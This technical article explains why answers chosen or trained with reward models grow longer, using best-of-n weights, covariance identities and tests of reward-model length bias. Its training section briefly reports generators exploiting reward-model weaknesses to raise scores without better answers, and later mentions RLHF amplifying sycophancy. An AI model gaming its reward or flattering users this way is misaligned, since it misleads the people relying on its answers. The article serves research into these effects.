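# Why outputs chosen by a reward model are long: separating the generator's tendencies from the selector's preferences

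## Generators, reward models and the growth of answer length

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an answer a single score, which estimates how good people would find it. Developers use reward models either to pick the highest-scoring of several answers from a language model or to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers itself. With both methods, the answers have often been longer than the original language model's, and it is not obvious which part of the system makes them longer.

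Suppose a language model averages 200 words per answer. A developer builds a system that draws two answers from it for each question, scores both with a reward model and returns the higher-scoring one. The returned answers average 250 words. The extra 50 words could come from the reward model, if it gives long answers high scores simply for being long. They could also come from the language model, if only its longest answers contain a worked example or a second reason, because then a reward model whose scores didn't depend on length would still choose long answers. A developer who wants shorter answers has to know the cause, because the reward model needs repair in the first case, but replacing it may change very little in the second.

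The generator is the language model that produces the candidate answers. Papers on reinforcement learning call it the policy. The selector chooses among the candidates or scores them for training. It is usually a reward model, but it can also be a human judge or a rule such as "return the longest answer". A selector "prefers" long answers if it scores or ranks them higher.

### Building a reward model

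A generator starts as a pretrained model, trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, trains it further to imitate example answers, usually written by people. The SFT model is the usual baseline for measuring growth in length. It already has a typical answer length, which depends on the examples and the pretraining text.

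Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore collect preference pairs, which consist of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-based web browser. They collected about 21,500 such comparisons and trained their reward models on around 16,000 of them.

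Most reward models learn from these pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the model sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to that prompt.

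A preference label records which answer won but not why. If annotators chose the more complete answer, and that answer was usually longer, a reward model can fit much of the data by tracking completeness, length, or a mixture of the two.

### Selecting and training with it

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest use of a reward model. The system samples n answers to a prompt, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. Nakano and colleagues used 4, 16 or 64 samples, and the system in the opening example uses two. The method leaves the generator unchanged, so it requires no training, only more computation for each answer.

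The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the generator produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the generator so that high-scoring answers become more likely. When the preference labels come from people, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the reward model is imperfect, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the generator may drift far from that model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses, raising its score without giving better answers.

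The penalty rests on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the generator in training gives to answer y, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.05, the value they used for their final models, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the SFT model loses about 0.12 points. A large β keeps the generator's answers, and so usually their length, near where they began.

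Most of the training discussed in the literature on answer length uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of answers that score better than expected and lowers the probability of those that score worse. A second network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO also limits the size of each update so that the generator changes gradually. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, doesn't use a value function. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, compares each score with the group's average, and makes the above-average answers more likely.

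### Length, verbosity and length bias

Length is a count of tokens, words or characters. Papers differ in which they use, and the figures do not convert exactly. Verbosity is length that adds nothing useful. It is much harder to measure, because that requires a standard for what the answer needed to contain.

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) supply such a standard for a narrow class of prompts. They wrote a minimal sufficient answer for each of 304 prompts, the shortest one that is still correct and clear, and they count how many characters longer a model's answer is. If the minimal answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is "Canberra", then "The capital of Australia is Canberra." has 29 excess characters. They argue that without this baseline, a character count would mix necessary content with padding. The method needs prompts that have an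 agreed short answer, and they revised or dropped those on which reviewers kept disagreeing. A request to explain inflation or plan a week in Lisbon has no such answer, which is one reason most research on reward models reports length and leaves readers to infer verbosity.

A preference for longer answers can be reasonable. Nakano and colleagues gave their labellers a list of criteria that ranked additional helpful information above the amount of irrelevant information, so a labeller who followed the list would often be right to choose the longer answer. The problem is more acute with summaries, because a summary that covers more of the original is usually longer, and whether the added coverage is worth the space depends on the reader. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), researchers at OpenAI tried to spare their labellers this decision. They asked the labellers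 to imagine that a 100-token summary had a budget of 100 tokens and a 200-token summary a budget of 200, and to say which used its budget better. They found that length had no significant effect on judged quality under this rule.

Length bias is a reward model's tendency to score answers by length beyond what length contributes to quality. Scoring an answer higher when its opening sentence is repeated at the end is length bias, but scoring it higher because it includes a second relevant reason is not. A reward model can also be biased towards answers that are too short. In practice, a preference for length is hard to distinguish from a preference for quality because useful content also makes answers longer. A researcher who sees scores rise with length therefore needs an independent measure of quality before calling the rise a bias.

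### Early reports

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. To limit the effect of length on judgements of quality, they kept only posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long. Even within this narrow range, their models "learned to generate longer summaries". When they applied the models to news articles, summaries from the SFT model with 6.7 billion parameters averaged 127 characters, and those from its counterpart after reinforcement learning averaged 175. For the pair with 1.3 billion parameters, the averages were 138 and 166.

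"Learning to summarize from human feedback" explains the growth in length by reporting that labellers favoured longer summaries under the token limit, and that its reward models leaned towards them as well. By its estimate, differences in length explained about a third of the gap in labellers' preferences between the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback and the one trained without it. That estimate covers how much length helped the model trained with feedback win comparisons, but leaves open what made its summaries longer.

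In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois and colleagues compared several ways of learning from preference pairs on general instructions. Their SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters, compared with 570 for best-of-16 sampling and 637 for PPO. (The paper gives the PPO figure in tokens, but the PPO model was limited to 300 tokens per answer, so characters must be meant.) For best-of-16, they sampled candidates at a higher temperature, which makes output more varied, than they used for the SFT model alone, so some of the increase from 278 to 570 may come from the generator's settings rather than the selection.

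Answers can also grow longer when the preference labels come from a language model instead of people. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compares a summarisation model trained on human preferences with one trained on a language model's preferences. The summaries shown to human evaluators averaged 161 characters for the model trained on human feedback and 164 for the one trained on AI feedback, against 132 for the SFT model.

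Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, cite six earlier papers that had noted longer outputs after RLHF, and write that this work "largely dismissed it as an artifact of PPO". They count WebGPT among the six, although Nakano and colleagues compare their tuned and untuned models on human preference, not length. The description does not fit Stiennon and colleagues well, since they pointed to their labellers and their reward model. The PPO explanation is also hard to reconcile with the best-of-16 figure in *AlpacaFarm*, because best-of-n sampling does not use PPO. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes growth in length under GRPO as well.

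### Four explanations

The growth has four possible explanations, which are not mutually exclusive. The selector may prefer longer answers because they are longer. Singhal and colleagues came to see reward models as the main source of growth in their own experiments. The generator may tend toward length, either because it produces long answers whatever the selector does or because its best content appears in long answers. The training algorithm may add length even where the reward does not depend on it, through how it spreads credit for a score over an answer's tokens or how it limits updates. Finally, growth may depend on the selector and generator together. A selector that strongly prefers length cannot increase it if every candidate answer has 200 words, and a generator whose answers vary widely in length shows no growth if the selector picks at random.

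We cannot decide between these explanations from the returned answers alone. To see why, suppose that in a simple version of the opening example, every answer has either 100 or 300 words and the system returns the better of two.

| What the generator produces | How the selector chooses | Generator's average | Average of returned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 300 words equally often | Takes the longer answer | 200 words | 250 words |
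| 100 and 300 words equally often, with a worked example only in the 300-word answers | Takes an answer with a worked example, and ignores length | 200 words | 250 words |
| 300 words three times out of four | Picks at random | 250 words | 250 words |

When half of all draws are long, at least one of two draws is long three times out of four, which gives the average of 250 words. All three systems return answers of the same lengths in the same proportions. The generator's average length distinguishes the system with the random selector from the other two, but it can't show whether a selector rewards length or worked examples, because in both cases the generator averages 200 words and the selected answers average 250.

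Training has the same difficulty in a more general form. Liu and colleagues give the generator that would best satisfy the objective with a KL penalty:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the starting model, usually the SFT model, τ is the strength of the penalty (the β of the earlier formula), and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's probability after training is therefore its probability under the starting model multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. If a 300-word answer ends up three times as likely as a 100-word answer, the starting model may already have favoured it three to one, with the reward model scoring the two equally. Or the starting model may have given both the same probability, with the reward model scoring the long answer higher by 1.1τ, since e^1.1 is about 3. The trained model's answers alone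 are not enough to distinguish these cases. PPO and GRPO only approximate this ideal solution, so some of a real trained model's answer length may come from neither factor.

To separate the generator's effect on answer length from the reward model's, a researcher needs access that users of the finished system don't have. The researcher needs a sample of answers from the starting model, the reward model's score for each answer, including those it did not select, and a way to change one component while keeping the other fixed.

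## How selection turns a preference into longer answers

Before running best-of-n sampling, a researcher can use a sample of the generator's answers to a prompt and their reward scores to calculate how much longer the selected answers will be. The increase depends on how much the answers vary in length and how closely their scores follow their length. A version of this calculation applies to training with a KL penalty.

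### The distribution of selected answers

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the generator produces answer y, and let r(y) be the reward model's score for that answer. Let F(s) be the share of the generator's answers that score s or less, so an answer with F(r(y)) = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of them.

Best-of-n returns y if y is among the n independent draws and the other n − 1 all score lower. Each of the others scores lower with probability F(r(y)), so all of them do with probability F(r(y))^(n−1). Since y could have been any of the n draws, the probability that the system returns it is

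π_n(y) = n · F(r(y))^(n−1) · π(y).

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, use this formula to compare best-of-n with training. Both methods reweight the generator's distribution toward higher-scoring answers. In best-of-n, an answer's probability is multiplied by its selection weight, n · F(r(y))^(n−1). With n = 16, the highest-scoring answers become nearly 16 times as likely, and an answer at the 90th percentile of reward becomes about 3.3 times as likely. An answer at the 83rd percentile stays about as likely as before, and one at the median becomes about 1/2,000 as likely.

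The weight depends only on an answer's rank, so doubling all the reward model's scores, or applying any other increasing function to them, would not change which answers are selected.

The derivation assumes that no two draws have the same score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, handle a finite set of answers, where the same answer can come up twice. The best of n draws scores s or less only if all n draws do, which has probability F(s)^n. Subtracting the probability that all n score strictly below s gives the probability that the best draw scores exactly s. In the earlier example, where answers of 100 and 300 words are equally common and the selector takes the longer of two, the probability of a 300-word answer is 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4. The formula without ties would give probabilities of 1 for the long answers and 1/2 for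 the short ones, which is impossible because they add up to more than 1. For answers of ordinary length the difference rarely matters, because a generator has so many possible answers that it seldom produces the same one twice.

### The covariance identity

Let L(y) be the length of an answer and w(y) its selection weight. The average length of the selected answers is the average of L · w over the generator's answers. The weights themselves average to 1, because the probabilities π_n(y) have to add up to 1. Subtracting the generator's average length therefore gives

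mean selected length − mean generated length = E[L · w] − E[L] · E[w] = Cov(L, w), with w = n · F(r)^(n−1),

where E and Cov are the average and the covariance over the generator's answers. The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to be above their averages together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this identity for any bounded feature of an answer. Their paper is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the identity also applies to length, which is bounded because developers cap the number of tokens a model may produce. The same relation appears in biology as the Price equation, in which selection changes the average of a trait by the covariance between the trait and reproductive success.

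The identity holds for any distribution of lengths and scores, provided there are no ties. If there are ties, w is instead the ratio of an answer's probability after selection to its probability before. In the example with 100-word and 300-word answers, the short answers have a weight of 0.5 and the long ones 1.5. The covariance is 50 words, which equals the increase from the generator's average of 200 to the selected average of 250.

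The covariance shows that the selector picks long answers more often, but not whether it picks them for their length or for the worked examples in them. A selector that picks at random gives every answer a weight of 1, so the covariance is zero and the average length doesn't change.

The covariance is also zero if the generator's answers never vary in length. Shapira and colleagues give a version for features that an answer either has or lacks, which shows how the effect fades as variation disappears. Let p be the share of the generator's answers that run over 300 words. Selection then changes that share by

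p · (1 − p) · (average weight of the long answers − average weight of the others).

If the difference in weights is 1, selection raises the share of long answers by 25 percentage points when that share starts at 50%, but by less than 5 points when it starts at 5%. The same selector therefore has much less effect on a generator that seldom writes long answers.

### A formula with three numbers

The covariance identity requires the selection weight of every answer, but an approximation needs only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the generator's answer lengths and the within-prompt correlation ρ between length and reward.

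Suppose that length and reward follow a bivariate normal distribution, in which each is bell-shaped and the average of one rises in a straight line with the other. An answer whose reward is z standard deviations above the mean then has an expected length of μ + ρσz. Its actual length differs from this by an amount unrelated to its reward, so choosing by reward leaves that part at zero on average. Best-of-n picks the answer with the largest z among n draws. If m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables,

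mean selected length ≈ μ + ρ · σ · m(n).

Statisticians call the length of the highest-reward answer a concomitant. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) states the general result and credits it to David and Galambos. It also gives the variance, which implies that with ρ = 0.4 and n = 16 the lengths of the selected answers have a standard deviation of about 0.94σ, almost as large as the generator's. Selection moves the length distribution up without narrowing it much, so the spread of the returned answers gives little sign of selection.

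The value of m(n) comes from an integral, which *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives in a more general form:

m(n) = n ∫ x · Φ(x)^(n−1) · φ(x) dx.

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution, so the selection weight n · F^(n−1) appears again with Φ in place of F. The last column of the table below shows the increase for ρ = 0.4 and σ = 50 words.

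| n | m(n) | Increase in mean length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 11 words |
| 4 | 1.03 | 21 words |
| 8 | 1.42 | 28 words |
| 16 | 1.77 | 35 words |
| 32 | 2.07 | 41 words |

The second sample adds 11 words, while the 17th to 32nd samples add 6 in total. If σ is zero, the increase is zero for every n, whatever the distributions. The increase is also zero when ρ is zero, but this relies on assuming bell-shaped distributions and a straight-line relationship. Without those assumptions, a selector with zero correlation can still pick long answers.

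The approximation can fail badly when lengths have a hard limit. In the example with 100-word and 300-word answers, σ is 100 and ρ is 1 for a selector that takes the longest. For n = 2 the formula gives 256 words, close to the true value of 250. For n = 16 it gives 377 words, though no answer is longer than 300.

The growth in length depends on the product of ρ and σ, so it isn't enough to determine either one separately. In *AlpacaFarm*, the best-of-16 answers were on average 292 characters longer than the SFT model's. If the candidates were on average as long as the SFT model's answers, despite their higher sampling temperature, ρσ would have to be about 165 characters. That could result from a correlation of 0.5 and a spread of 330 characters, or from scores that depend less on length (a correlation of 0.3) and a generator whose answers vary more in length (a spread of 550 characters).

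Gui and colleagues got a very different result with best-of-8 on a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The selected answers beat the base model's answers at a high rate, but their average length barely changed. This is consistent with the theory, because if the same reward selects the answers and decides the comparison, best-of-n beats a single draw with probability n/(n + 1), or 8/9 for n = 8, for any generator and reward model. The length of the winners depends on ρσ, which must have been small in their experiment if the approximation held.

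The calculation so far applies to one prompt. For a set of prompts, the average increase is the average of ρσ multiplied by m(n). Averaging ρ and σ separately before multiplying them can produce a large error. Suppose half the prompts are factual questions with σ = 20 words and ρ = 0, and the other half are requests for advice with σ = 80 words and ρ = 0.8. The average of ρσ is 32 words, so the average increase at n = 16 is 57 words. Multiplying the separate averages gives 50 × 0.4 = 20 words, which would put the increase at only 35 words.

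### The same relation in training

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a similar formula. In the ideal solution given earlier, here called π_β, an answer's probability is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), with β as the strength of the penalty. Selection pressure rises as β falls, so it is convenient to write k = 1/β and ask how the mean length changes with k. The mean length is

E[L] = Σ L(y) · π_ref(y) · e^(k·r(y)) / Σ π_ref(y) · e^(k·r(y)).

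Differentiating with respect to k brings down a factor of r(y) in each sum. By the quotient rule, the derivative is E[L · r] − E[L] · E[r], with both averages taken over the answers of π_β. Therefore

d(mean length) / d(1/β) = Cov(L, r) under the current policy π_β.

Shapira and colleagues prove this too, again for any bounded feature. (They use β for what is 1/β here.)

While the pressure is weak and the policy is still close to the starting model, mean length grows by about ρ · σ · σ_r / β, where σ_r is the standard deviation of the reward scores for the prompt. If length and reward are bivariate normal, this holds for every β, because the exponential weighting shifts the means and leaves the covariance unchanged. The ratio σ_r/β then takes the place of m(n) in best-of-n. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, a β of about 0.57 lengthens answers as much as best-of-16 does.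 At β = 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, σ_r/β would be 20, and a generator with ρσ = 20 words would add 400 words. Few distributions stay normal that far from their mean, but the comparison suggests that a penalty of that size permits much more pressure than best-of-16 applies.

Unlike best-of-n, training also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score is equivalent to halving β in training but has no effect on best-of-n. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore lead to different trained models, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. GRPO removes most of this dependence because it usually divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. The initial growth in length is then proportional to ρσ, as in best-of-n.

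Real training runs don't reach the ideal solution, so the size of the effect has to be measured. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested whether the covariance predicts the effects of training. They used a generator with 1.7 billion parameters and several edited versions of one reward model. The edited versions scored features such as headers, lists and closing summaries higher or lower than a control version did. Before training, they drew 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from each of six checkpoints of the generator. They computed the within-prompt covariance between each feature, including length, and the edit's change to the reward. Most runs used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt.

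After 200 steps, the covariance explained 84% of the differences in length between the generators trained on the edited reward models and those trained on the control. Wang and colleagues also tried forecasting the changes from how far a score fell when they deleted a feature from an answer. This worked reasonably well for headers and lists but explained only 7% of the change in length. They attribute the gap to changes in reward that no list of deletable features captures. For instance, a reward model edited to favour headers may also raise the scores of longer answers that contain headers by more than the headers alone account for.

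These percentages leave out two of the eight edited reward models. Both raised the score for closing summaries and lowered it for headers, and answers grew until 48% hit the length limit under one model and 30% under the other. Wang and colleagues excluded both models under a rule they had set in advance, so the forecast's success applies only to edits that don't push answers to the limit in this way.

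The theory predicted the direction and relative size of the changes better than their absolute size. With β = 0.005, the ideal solution implies that length should change by 200 times its covariance with the change in reward, but the fitted multiplier was 49. In a separate test on formatting, Wang and colleagues cut β from 0.01 to 0.0025. The ideal solution predicts four times as much eventual change, but they measured about 1.9 times as much. The initial speed of the change hardly depended on β, which is consistent with the learning rate and number of steps setting the early response and the penalty mattering only later. A developer can use the covariance to compare two reward models before training, but multiplying it by 1/β would overestimate the growth in length.

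The covariance can also change during training. When Wang and colleagues recomputed it for formatting after 400 steps, it was 0.68 of its starting value in the runs where the edit had made formatting more rewarding. Where the edit had made formatting less rewarding, the covariance roughly doubled in magnitude under one setting of β and changed sign under another. Measuring the covariance on the starting model's answers therefore helps forecast the first part of training, but later forecasts require measuring it again on new answers.

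### Why the correlation belongs to the pair

The correlation ρ is computed over a particular set of answers written by the generator. Its value therefore depends on the generator as well as on how strongly the reward model favours long answers.

Suppose a reward model gives one point for a worked example and ignores everything else. One generator includes a worked example in every 300-word answer and in no 100-word answer, so ρ is 1. Another includes one in half of its answers of either length, so ρ is 0. Best-of-n with this same reward model returns longer answers from the first generator but not from the second.

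Lamparth and colleagues make the point formally. They measure a reward model's reliance on features such as length by the coefficients of the best linear fit to its scores on a given distribution of answers. They stress that these coefficients depend on the distribution as well as the reward model, so the same measurement on a trained generator's answers generally gives different values. A reward model's correlation with length in a benchmark of someone else's answers may therefore be a poor estimate of ρ in a developer's own system.

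A reward model's preference, measured on one set of answers, can still indicate the direction in which selection will shift another set. Shapira and colleagues scored agreeing and correcting answers to prompts that contained a user's mistaken belief, and sorted the prompts by which kind received the higher average reward. They then ran best-of-n with a different generator. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This result is specific to sycophancy, and a researcher would still need answers from the generator in use to estimate the size of the shift.

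### Selector effect, generator effect and interaction

With these formulas, we can define the two contributions to length precisely. Let M(G, S) be the mean length of the answers that selector S chooses from generator G's candidates. The baseline selector chooses at random. Choosing one of n candidates at random is the same as drawing a single answer, so M(G, random) is the generator's mean length.

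The selector effect for generator G is the change in length when the reward model replaces random choice and the generator stays the same:

M(G, reward model) − M(G, random).

The generator effect under selector S is the change when generator B replaces generator A and the selector stays the same:

M(B, S) − M(A, S).

The interaction is the selector effect for B minus the selector effect for A. It also equals the generator effect under the reward model minus the generator effect under random choice, because both differences expand to the same four terms.

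In the normal approximation, the selector effect is ρσ · m(n), and the generator effect under random choice is μ_B − μ_A. The interaction is m(n) · (ρ_B σ_B − ρ_A σ_A), so it is zero only if ρσ is the same for both generators.

The following figures are invented for illustration. Generator A's answers have a mean length of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. Generator B's have a mean of 260 and a standard deviation of 100. For both generators, the reward model's scores have a within-prompt correlation of 0.4 with answer length, and the system uses n = 16.

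| | Random choice | Reward model, best of 16 | Selector effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 200 | 235 | 35 |
| Generator B | 260 | 331 | 71 |
| Generator effect | 60 | 95 | Interaction: 35 |

(The differences come from unrounded values, so some are a word away from what the rounded cells give.)

Suppose a developer replaces generator A with generator B and random choice with the reward model, and the answers grow by 131 words. If the reward model is introduced first, it adds 35 words, or 27% of the increase, and the change of generator adds 95. If the generator is changed first, that adds 60 words, and the reward model then adds 71, or 54%. The reward model's share of the increase therefore depends on the order of the changes, even though the starting point and the finished system are the same.

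The difference comes from B's wider spread, which gives the reward model more long answers to choose from. A hypothetical generator with A's mean of 200 words and B's spread of 100 would show this more clearly. Under random choice, replacing A with this generator would not change the average answer length, and a researcher who compared only the generators' averages would conclude that they were equivalent. Under the reward model, the hypothetical generator's chosen answers would average 271 words, compared with 235 for A.

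Measuring growth in percentages reduces the interaction but doesn't remove it, because the reward model lengthens A's answers by 18% and B's by 27%. The percentages would match if B's spread were 65 words, the same fraction of its mean as A's. Whether two components interact can therefore depend on whether growth is measured in words or percentages.

### Averaging over the two orders

One way to avoid choosing an order is to average over both, so that neither component gets a larger share for coming first. The selector then accounts for 53 words, or 41% of the increase, and the generator for 78 words, or 59%. In game theory this is the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it.

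Averaging splits the interaction equally between the selector and the generator. The data don't require an equal split, because the interaction's 35 words arise only when B's wider spread and the reward model are both present. The split also affects which component contributes more: the generator if the reward model came first or the two orders are averaged, and the selector if the generator came first. Reporting the three parts separately is more informative, with 35 words from the selector acting on A, 60 from the change in the generator's mean, and 35 from the interaction.

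The averaged shares also understate what a repair would achieve. Starting from generator B with the reward model, switching to random choice would shorten the answers by 71 words, compared with an averaged share of 53. Keeping the reward model and going back to generator A would shorten them by 95 words, compared with a share of 78. The two reductions add up to 166 words, more than the 131 by which the answers grew, because either repair alone removes the interaction and the sum therefore counts it twice.

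The example also assumes that ρ is 0.4 for both generators, which need not hold for a real reward model. Suppose the score is a fixed amount per word plus a component that is unrelated to length and varies equally for A and B. If ρ is 0.4 for A, it must be about 0.66 for B, because length varies more in B's answers and so accounts for more of the variation in score. The answers the reward model selects from B would then average about 376 words instead of 331. The selector's share of the increase would be 20% if the reward model were added first and 66% if the generator were changed first. A researcher who measured ρ on A's answers and applied it to B would underestimate both the increase in length and the range of shares that could be attributed to the selector.

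Even when measured correctly, the selector effect can include more than length bias. It compares the reward model's choices with random ones, so it also counts any length added by choosing better answers. Some of the 71 words may belong to worked examples or qualifications that readers want. A developer who suspects a bias would learn more from a comparison with a reward model that still scores quality but doesn't reward length. That comparison adds a third column to the table, and its values can't be calculated from μ, σ and ρ.

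## Measuring a reward model's preference for length

The formulas for selection use the correlation between length and reward within each prompt. Many papers instead report the pooled correlation, computed across answers to many prompts. A researcher can also lengthen an answer without changing its correctness and see how the score changes. These three measurements can give different results for the same reward model, even on whether it favours long or short answers.

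### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

The pooled correlation is the correlation between score and length across all the answers to many prompts. To find the within-prompt correlation, a researcher computes the correlation separately for each prompt's answers, then averages the results.

Suppose a generator has four equally likely answers to each of two questions. On both questions, the reward model scores an accurate answer two points higher than an inaccurate one.

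| Question | Short, inaccurate | Short, accurate | Long, inaccurate | Long, accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the Berlin Wall fall? | 40 words, score 0 | 40 words, score 2 | 60 words, score 0 | 60 words, score 2 |
| Why did the Berlin Wall fall? | 200 words, score 4 | 200 words, score 6 | 300 words, score 4 | 300 words, score 6 |

For each question, the long answers have the same average score as the short ones, so the within-prompt correlation between length and score is zero. Across all eight answers, the correlation is 0.84 because the "why" question has both longer answers and higher scores.

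The pooled correlation of 0.84 does not affect which answers best-of-n returns. All its candidates respond to one prompt, so it never compares an answer to the "when" question with an answer to the "why" question. With this reward model, best-of-n returns more accurate answers, but their average length stays at 50 words for the "when" question and 250 for the "why" question for any n, if it breaks ties at random.

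The pooled covariance is the sum of two parts:

pooled covariance = average covariance within prompts + covariance between the prompts' mean lengths and mean scores.

In the example, the first part is 0 and the second is 200. The covariance identity for selection applies to one prompt at a time, so it doesn't include the second part.

The second part also depends on the constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves arbitrary in each prompt's scores. If we subtract four points from the score of every answer to the "why" question, the reward model makes the same choices, but the pooled correlation falls from 0.84 to zero.

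The pooled correlation can also be near zero when a reward model favours the longer answers to every prompt, if answers to the prompts that need long answers tend to get low scores. Hard mathematics problems could have this effect, since their solutions are long and often wrong.

A pooled correlation does matter when a developer compares scores across prompts. For example, a developer who builds a training set by keeping every answer that scores above 3 would keep all the answers to the "why" question and none of the answers to the other question.

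### Correlations among eight answers

Singhal and colleagues measured the within-prompt correlation between length and reward for reward models trained on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with preferences derived from upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, under instructions that made one less helpful. For each reward model, they computed the correlation within sets of eight answers to the same prompt and averaged it across sets. The average was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

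A correlation computed from eight answers is noisy. If length and reward were unrelated and normally distributed, the correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.38. Averaging the correlations over many prompts removes most of this noise, as long as the researcher keeps their signs. The average of their absolute values would be about 0.31 even if there were no relationship.

We can compare these correlations with the preference data by converting each one to the probability that the longer of two answers gets the higher score. If length and reward are bivariate normal with correlation ρ, this probability is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

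| Dataset | Within-prompt correlation | Longer answer scores higher (implied) | Longer answer preferred in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | 76% | 55.7% |
| Stack | 0.55 | 69% | 59.6% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 73% | 63.1% |

A modest imbalance towards longer answers in the labels seems to have become a strong preference in the reward models, most of all for WebGPT, where the reward model agreed with only 61.5% of the labels in the evaluation data. The comparison is rough, because the correlations come from a generator's answers and the last column from the answers in the dataset.

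To find the reason, Singhal and colleagues tracked the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one for each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs this margin stayed close to zero, which means that the reward model had learned little about them. The preferred answer was usually the longer one when the margin was large and positive, and usually the shorter one when the margin was large and negative, meaning that the model scored the rejected answer much higher. They suggest that the reward models relied too much on a small set of easy pairs in which the longer answer was preferred.

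They also tried balancing the data by removing pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. After retraining, the within-prompt correlation was −0.13 for WebGPT and −0.09 for Stack, though the reward models' accuracy also fell. For RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62. Length alone cannot predict the labels in balanced data, so the RLCD reward model may have learned to reward something else that the generator's longer answers tend to contain.

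### Rewriting an answer to make it longer

A correlation cannot separate the effect of length from that of features that accompany it, so some researchers vary length directly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems whose answers are easy to check. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, with the same final answer. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171 and the verbose correct ones 477.

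They gave these solutions to five reward models and counted how often each scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. If verbosity had no effect on the scores, the rate would be the same for both versions of the correct solution.

| Reward model | Concise correct beats incorrect | Verbose correct beats incorrect | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
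| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

OpenAssistant's 2023 DeBERTa model performs no better than chance when the solutions have similar lengths, but picks the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution is much longer, so its apparent skill comes from the rewriting. The four newer models distinguish correct from incorrect solutions fairly well but give verbose solutions lower scores. Fein and colleagues note that the developers of these models curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and conclude that this can create the opposite bias.

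A reward model isn't necessarily wrong to penalize verbosity, since many readers would not want a 477-word solution to an arithmetic problem for a ten-year-old. Fein and colleagues therefore require only that verbosity alone not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one. AllenAI-Llama-8B fails this test on many problems. It prefers the wrong solution 19% of the time when the correct one is concise and 44% of the time when the correct one is verbose.

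The rewrites change more than length. The instruction asked for more explanation, more detail on each step and additional context, so some rewrites may explain the solution better. The dataset also has no verbose version of the incorrect solution, so we can't tell whether DeBERTa gives higher scores to any long solution or only to a correct one with a fuller explanation.

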